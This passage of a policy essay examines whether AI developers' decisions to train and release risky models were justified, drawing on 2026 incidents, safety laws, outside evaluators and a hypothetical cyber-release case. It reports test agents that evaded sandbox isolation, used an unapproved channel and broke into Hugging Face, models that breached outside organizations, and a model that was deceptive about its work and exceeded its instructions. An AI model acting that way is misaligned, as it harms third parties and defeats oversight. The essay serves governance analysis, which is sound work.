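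These commitments don't cover a close race against a careless rival, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by delaying. Such a race is also likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the commitments don't cover, and in November 2026 it delayed a training run without being obliged to.

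Critics object to both the change itself and the new terms. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on the earlier promises and that breaking them makes future cooperation harder, although he credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, notes that the company's published safety goals aren't hard commitments either.

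Anthropic's defence is reasonable but incomplete. Stopping alone might only hand the lead to someone worse, and admitting that it won't keep a promise to do so is more honest than pretending it will. But a promise that depends on rivals' behaviour is much harder to check, because an outsider has to know what the rivals are doing and what Anthropic knew about them.

### Four arguments that a risky model is necessary

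Developers seldom make a full necessity claim, but they do make arguments that could be part of one. The four questions about purpose, effectiveness, alternatives and the amount of risk can be applied to each argument.

#### Safety research needs the most capable models

Anthropic warns that a responsible developer that stops while others continue would lose its ability to do safety research. Safety research would count as a valid purpose under almost any rule, and access to powerful models clearly helps with it. The best defence of this argument for continuing is that weaker models may not have the faults that matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, a researcher who studied only last year's model could miss how next year's model would deceive its users.

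The argument is weakest at justifying the amount of risk. It supports training a model and studying it in isolation, but not selling it to millions of people or using it to build its successor. Anthropic already separates some of these activities. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a more capable model to develop new ones, though safety work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use.

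A developer may be right to argue that sales pay for the research, but the purpose of selling is then to raise money, and the developer would have to show that safer products couldn't raise enough.

#### A rival would do it anyway

Used alone, this argument contains no purpose to assess under the first question, only the claim that the harm will happen regardless. Developers can repair it by making it their purpose to lower the total risk from AI. That is a good purpose, but they then have to show that going ahead lowers that risk.

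Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the best case that competition can spread safety practices. He argues that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top", in which others copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

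Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore lowers the total risk only if it reduces risk in other ways by more than this speedup adds. His evidence that it does is mainly his own experience and his judgment of the company's record. He can see what recruits say, but he is badly placed to judge what would have happened without Anthropic, and he has a large stake in the answer.

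Even if a rival would release an equally dangerous model in three months, a developer that goes first exposes people to the danger three months earlier. The argument that a rival would release such a model anyway can also become circular, like the German government's state-of-the-art defence of temperature windows, because each company can cite the other's plans as evidence that restraint is pointless.

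#### The benefits can't be had any other way

Amodei expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine, in science and in reducing poverty. Few people would object to those goals. If AI can help researchers cure a disease sooner, some patients will die because of any delay, and a cautious regulator could easily overlook them.

"The benefits of AI" is as broad a purpose as "housing" was in the wetland cases, and many different models could serve it. The developer would have to show what this model can do that existing models, a specialized medical system or the same model with better safeguards could not. It would also have to show why the benefits require a general release, since it could often give a hospital or laboratory access without releasing the model to the public.

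Developers' most common alternative is to wait. Waiting gives up only the benefit the technology would have provided during the delay. If a developer delays a medical model by six weeks, people go without its help for those six weeks, and the question is whether the extra safety is worth that.

#### National security

Amodei writes, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." This argument is worth taking seriously because a democratic government can regulate its own developers but not a rival state's, and a large military advantage could be hard to reverse.

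The argument supports keeping a lead, but not taking every risk that might extend it. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. That is a real loss, and it rules out a long pause by one side alone, but it leaves room for some delay.

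A model also can't preserve a country's lead if a rival state steals the model. Anthropic recommends that the industry secure models that can automate AI research even against top-tier states, but it plans only ambitious research projects towards that level of security and says it can't make guarantees alone. Until a company can protect such a model, training it might help the rival.

There are also alternatives that don't require a developer to accept more risk at home. Amodei himself wants the United States to keep its export controls and seek an agreement with China on AI safety. These measures may not be enough, but a developer that says the added risk is necessary should have to explain why they aren't.

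A private company is an odd choice to judge national security. The trade panel in the Russian case deferred to a state on that state's own security interests. An AI developer has no similar claim to deference, and a government that needed a model could say so itself.

### What the law requires

Laws now require some developers to publish safety frameworks, and officials can check parts of them. The table also includes a voluntary agreement.

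| Rule | What the company judges | What it discloses | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Whether a model's severe risks are acceptable | Its framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office, and a public summary | The European Commission, which can demand restrictions or withdrawal |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Whether its system falls outside the high-risk category | Its written assessment, if an authority asks | National authorities |
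| California's SB 53 | Which risks are acceptable and which safeguards are enough | Its framework and reports on its models | Nobody in advance; the state can seek fines |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Whether its controls are adequate | Information for an outside auditor | Nobody |

A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models by signing the code of practice. The code requires it to give reasons for going ahead, which is why OpenAI documents its justification for accepting a risk. No other rule discussed here comes as close to making a developer defend its decision in writing to a public authority. But the developer has to explain only why the risk is acceptable, so it can satisfy the code without considering whether a less capable model would have been enough.

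The AI Act puts AI used in sensitive areas, such as hiring and education, in a high-risk category with extra duties. Under Article 6(3), a provider may decide that its own system doesn't belong there, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document that judgment before selling the system, and a national authority can reject it later. This is close to pure self-certification with later review, although the provider certifies low risk rather than necessity. As with food ingredients that manufacturers declare safe themselves, much depends on whether authorities review these judgments.

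California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers the models they use internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small, since $1 million is about 0.001% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it listed its shares in November 2026. Unless regulators found many violations, bad publicity would probably deter a company more than the fine.

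A law that enforces a company's own promises also gives the company a reason to promise less. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's SB 53, not its more ambitious Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise addresses the law's requirements in documents separate from its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy. California may therefore be unable to fine the companies for breaching the Preparedness Framework or the Responsible Scaling Policy.

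This separation makes some sense, because if every goal were legally binding, companies would publish only goals they were sure to meet. But it means that nobody may be able to enforce the policies that get the most public attention.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also writes safety frameworks into law. The White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is weaker than any of these laws. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can tell the board that the company is ignoring its own controls, but because the accord is voluntary, the company can still release the model.

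Amodei now argues that voluntary commitments are not enough. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, independent evaluators inside AI companies, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a much more capable model to improve its successors. He also wants regulators to be able to block the training or deployment of a model that reaches certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

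That would take the final decision away from the developer, but the regulator would still judge only safety, so a developer would not have to show that anyone needed its model. A developer whose model failed could not release it anyway by arguing that a rival was about to release something worse, unless lawmakers added an exception for necessity. Lawmakers would then have to decide who judges whether the exception applies.

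## How AI developers have judged their own risks, and what a credible necessity claim would require

AI companies made several large decisions about risk in 2026, mostly on their own authority. They tested models that could attack other people's computers, paused training and restarted it, released one dangerous model in stages and shelved another. They did not claim that any of these decisions was necessary, but the same questions apply: who judged the risk, whether a less risky option existed, who checked, and what happened afterward.

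### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The tests used AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around this isolation, shared discoveries through an unapproved channel, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for answers to the test.

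OpenAI judged for itself that the tests were safe to run. It ran them without many of the safeguards it includes in the versions it sells. It had a sound reason for leaving out some of these, because testing a model that refuses to attack anything would not show what a criminal could do with it after getting past the refusals.

That reason doesn't apply to monitoring. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning and flagged suspicious behavior, but had not switched it on for these tests. Watching a model doesn't stop it from showing what it can do, so a monitored test would have served the same purpose with less risk. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because the company had used the incident to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behavior.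 Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That expense is significant but not prohibitive for a test of this kind.

OpenAI could also have limited how long the agents kept trying. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some tasks may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their unapproved channel. A test needs hard tasks to show when a model becomes able to do them. Unlike monitoring, though, a limit on effort would have hidden some of what a persistent model can do.

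OpenAI had also received warnings. In late May an internal team saw one agent using the unapproved channel and others reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant these observations were. They had the affected system rebuilt and let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

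Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security alert. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July and asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. The groups published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The review therefore concentrated on what the agents did and left out most of the weeks in which people at OpenAI could have stopped them. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own, fairly frank account of those weeks.

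### Anthropic's tests reach real organizations

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that Claude models had breached three organizations during testing. The tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* also mentions the breaches.

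Attacking real organizations did not serve the purpose of the tests. The same tests would have been less risky if set up correctly, and an outside engineer could have checked the setup before they ran. Anthropic designed the tests, judged that they were contained, and later supplied the public account of what went wrong.

### Stopping and restarting training

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company held back its largest planned run until 28 August, by which time it had introduced new security requirements. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier pause, when the company cut off its employees' access to a model that behaved unexpectedly, then restored limited access.

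Under OpenAI's new requirements, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 20 September, an agent in training got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Staff apparently took much longer than the rule allowed, unless OpenAI did not class the alert as severe.

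The company then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. It has since built a central system that can halt a model within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. An automatic stop of this kind would have been less risky than waiting for staff in September.

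The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI takes the risk seriously, because it lost research time to them, but weaker evidence that it can tell when the danger has passed. OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them, and an agent got out again 23 days after the company restarted its largest run. That agent may have had nothing to do with the run, but it got past the improved defenses.

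### Releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and in it the company also judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

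OpenAI chose a less risky option than an unrestricted release. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers could use the advanced cyber skills at first, and a program for people who defend computer systems was to follow.

Its evidence for the refusals was encouraging but incomplete. When testers used tricks to get forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defenses, such as software that blocks dangerous conversations, but the refusal rate alone is weak evidence of whether a determined attacker would fail.

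OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack targets it had not been told to attack. In a simulation of very difficult cyber tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best followed human intentions.

By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that Astra was more likely than the earlier model to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

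Both results may be correct, since a model can behave well in one kind of test and badly in another, and the public version has the filters that the institute's version lacked. But anyone who read only OpenAI's results would have concluded that Astra had nearly stopped exceeding its instructions. The difference between the two results is the strongest argument from 2026 for having a second party design some of the tests. The institute had tested Astra before release, but the results became public only on 28 September, after customers had started using the model.

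### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI said that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its own tests found that the model was more deceptive about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its instructions without asking. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. Training had made the model more persistent with difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized actions.

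The less risky option was easy to find because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. No outsider had to approve the decision, but it is credible because it went against the company's commercial interest.

It is less clear how far this restraint would extend. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, and thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business. A developer may resemble the chemical companies in Responsible Care, which seem to have prevented accidents but not pollution. It may reliably hold back a model that would annoy its customers, yet release one that is pleasant to use and mostly endangers people who don't use it.

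### Poor judgment or responsible behavior

Critics can point out that two leading companies misjudged whether their tests were contained, and that OpenAI did so again within weeks of strengthening its defenses. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and then resigned, blames the culture. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks the rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care.

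OpenAI's reorganization in July gives this criticism some support. Its safety teams now report to a vice president responsible for both research and safety. In a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), the chief research officer wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate. The company argues that the change gives safety staff an earlier say in decisions. That may be true, but staff who want to stop a project now answer to someone who is also responsible for getting research done.

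Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, makes the criticism most relevant to necessity. He describes OpenAI's position as "our RL [reinforcement learning] *must* occur" and says the company then merely tries to minimize incidents. He thinks training should happen only if the company can guarantee that it won't interfere with anyone else's systems. Thezvi replies that some expected damage is tolerable if it is well within what OpenAI could pay and OpenAI does pay it, but that damage without such a limit is a different matter. A factory poses the same problem if it can cause a disaster that costs more than the factory owns.

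The companies can also reasonably say in their defense that they published embarrassing details, gave up weeks of training and cancelled a product, even though no law clearly required most of this. OpenAI had little choice but to admit the Hugging Face break-in, since the victim had already announced it and investigators might well have traced it to OpenAI. But a company that mainly wanted to hide its failures would not have looked as hard for other cases as OpenAI later did. Its review found more, including over 50 in which agents posted users' images to photo-sharing sites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

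These two readings are compatible, because a company can be honest, as the disclosures suggest, and still judge its own defenses poorly, as the incidents suggest. If both are true, fines for lying would not have prevented the break-ins, but an outsider who examined the containment and asked why nobody had switched on the monitors might have prevented them.

A few months of cases can't show how often developers misjudge risks. Suppose one developer misjudges one decision in ten and another misjudges three in ten. After five decisions, the better developer has a 41% chance of at least one failure, and the worse one has a 17% chance of none. Five decisions are therefore too few to tell the two apart reliably, even in a fair sample. The actual cases aren't a fair sample, because they are the decisions that became news, and a company that searches its records thoroughly will look worse than one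 that doesn't search. There is also no comparable group of developers whose tests needed outside approval. And the harm so far has been limited, so the record doesn't show how companies would decide when facing the catastrophes their frameworks are meant to prevent.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic began with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

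The terms are fairly strong. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

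Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a nonprofit that was reviewing Anthropic's chapter on biological and chemical weapons, started in that tier. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more freedom after the review. An evaluator's next contract and its right to publish could therefore depend on what Anthropic thought of its last report.

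OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers and whether monitors would detect this. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

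Apollo's terms with OpenAI can affect what the public learns. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but if an employee reports that a manager ignored a warning, Apollo may have no other way to establish it.

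*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express, cites people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic responded that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. The terms changed within days of public attention and could change back when it fades, so a law should set them. The Financial Express published a sensible proposal that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what must stay secret.

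These arrangements do well on access and, at least for METR, on disclosure, but badly on independent checking, the condition with the strongest evidence. AI developers still choose their evaluators, as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors before the reform, and nobody routinely repeats the evaluators' tests.

Evaluators also can't make a company do anything. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organization, says that outside testing needs to come with measurement standards and a duty to fix what the testers find. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would make embedded evaluators mandatory. Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

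### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how developers might adapt the idea to frontier AI. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

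Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a run's safety case and any incidents would count in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for it. This is an unusually direct way to make decision-makers bear some of the consequences of being wrong. The guidelines also call for agents' records that nobody can alter, which would help any later investigator.

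However, everyone with a veto works for the company, and much of their wealth may depend on its success. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use or release of the finished model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each later stage too, but said only that its advisory group "may" review the decisions.

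A safety case also supports only part of a necessity claim, because it doesn't explain why anyone has to take the risk. OpenAI could add a short section to each safety case listing the smaller runs, weaker models or later dates it considered, and why it rejected them. In the July tests, someone might have noticed a blank entry next to "monitoring".

### A standards body run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves.

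Such a body could fix the weakness in the evaluator agreements by collecting fees from all developers and assigning evaluators itself. But it would need sanctions, so the nuclear industry's institute is a better model than the chemical industry's program.

The members would also need measures they can't adjust to suit themselves. On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.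 A limit based on perplexity would work only if an outside body ran the measurement.

### Secrecy, speed, expertise and foreign rivals

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A report that explained exactly how a model breaks into systems would help criminals do the same, which is a reason to limit what evaluators publish but not what they see. Commercial secrets are harder to handle, because the details of a training method may be both valuable to a rival and essential for judging the risk. To prevent leaks, the companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work, but an engineer will probably say less about a manager's mistakes with a colleague in the room.

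Outside review would be too slow for deciding whether to stop a run that has gone wrong, because no committee could decide within 30 minutes, but companies don't need permission to stop. They would need outside approval to start a dangerous test, restart after an incident or release a model, and they plan most of these well in advance. OpenAI's pauses lasted from 11 days to several weeks, and Anthropic chose to delay its latest training by six weeks, so a review of two or three weeks would not be out of proportion.

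Experts are scarce, and METR already works for both companies. Another measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but leave even fewer people to do the checking. Elon Musk's proposal that rival developers test each other's models would add evaluators who know where to look and want to find faults. Rivals would also have an incentive to report faults that don't exist, so a neutral body would have to repeat their most damaging results.

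The objection about foreign rivals is stronger against pausing than against checking. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when explaining its call for common standards. Chinese developers might not join any American scheme. But an evaluator inside a company can work while training continues, with little effect on the company's lead. Even delaying a release doesn't deprive the developer's country of the model, because the developer still has it and could give the government access.

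### A worked example: releasing a model with dangerous cyber skills

The following case is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented. A developer has a model that can find serious unknown flaws in widely used software and exploit them. It wants to release the model to everyone and claims that this is necessary.

Its first draft gives the purpose as "making our most capable model available to all". Only a general release can serve that purpose, so this wording makes the release necessary by definition, as "300 homes with a marina on this marsh" did for building on the wetland. A reviewer asks what need the release would meet. The developer replies, much as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues, that defenders have a brief "window" in which to use AI before attackers catch up. It restates the purpose as helping maintainers of important software repair serious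 flaws before similar models become widely available, which it expects in six months.

The developer then estimates what would happen in those six months under three options.

| Option | Serious flaws repaired | Serious attacks using the model |
|---|---|---|
| General release without cyber restrictions | 900 | 40 |
| General release with refusals | 300 | 10 |
| Full access for vetted defenders only | 800 | 2 |

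A general release repairs 100 more flaws than restricted access but leads to 38 more attacks. On these numbers, the developer's claim that a general release is necessary fails, even if it argues that no other option achieves 900 repairs. The European Court of Justice rejected the same kind of argument about lead paint because a somewhat less effective alternative can still be suitable. The developer might also close the gap in repairs by hiring more people to vet applicants for restricted access.

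Refusals do badly here because they also block defenders. But a version that refuses cyber requests works well for ordinary users, who want help with documents or routine programming. Serving them is a separate purpose and needs its own necessity claim. The developer should have to show what the new model does for these users that its previous one can't. Releasing both versions, as OpenAI did with Astra, would lead to about 12 attacks if the two figures add up. Ten of them would come from the public version, because anyone in the world can try to get around its refusals. The public version may therefore need more justification than the one with the dangerous skills switched on.

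The original claim could still hold if the facts were different. If vetting were so slow that defenders repaired only 100 flaws, restricted access would not serve the purpose. If anyone could already download an equally skilled model, a general release might add only a few attacks. But the developer should be allowed to count only models that already exist, not ones its rivals are planning.

Suppose the developer accepts this and applies for restricted access. It could believably claim, for example, that up to 500 vetted organizations should be allowed to use the model's full cyber skills for 90 days through the developer's own servers, because no safer option would repair most of the flaws in time. Keeping the model on its own servers would let the developer cut off a customer who misused it, whereas it could never recall a model that people had downloaded.

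As evidence, the developer would attach the results of a four-week trial with 20 organizations, including failures, and a record of each option it had rejected, such as waiting or using a weaker model. It would also commit to predictions that others can check, such as at least 300 repairs in the 90 days and about one serious attack through a vetted account. If the expected number of attacks is one, four or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so four would strongly suggest that the developer had underestimated the danger. The count would have to include suspected attacks because attackers hide what they do.

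A public authority would pick the checker from a list of qualified evaluators and pay it from a fund that all developers pay into. The checker would have three weeks before access began, and a second team would repeat a fifth of its tests. Both would examine the vetting and the monitoring as well as the model. The authority would make the decision, not the checker or the developer, and would settle disputes about what to publish.

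Permission would lapse after 90 days unless the developer applied again and compared its predictions with what happened. It would lapse immediately if the developer switched off the monitoring or failed to report an incident within 24 hours. To renew, the developer would have to show why dealing with the remaining flaws still required this model, since the argument about a six-month window gets weaker as the six months run out.

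The penalty has to outweigh the profit from a false claim. Suppose that hiding bad trial results would earn the developer an extra $60 million from a wider release, and the checker has an even chance of discovering the concealment. The penalty then has to exceed $120 million. The developer would deposit that sum beforehand so that the authority could collect it. If the developer had disclosed everything but was wrong, it would lose the permission and compensate the victims but keep the rest of its deposit, because losing $120 million for an honest mistake would give it less reason to report the next one.
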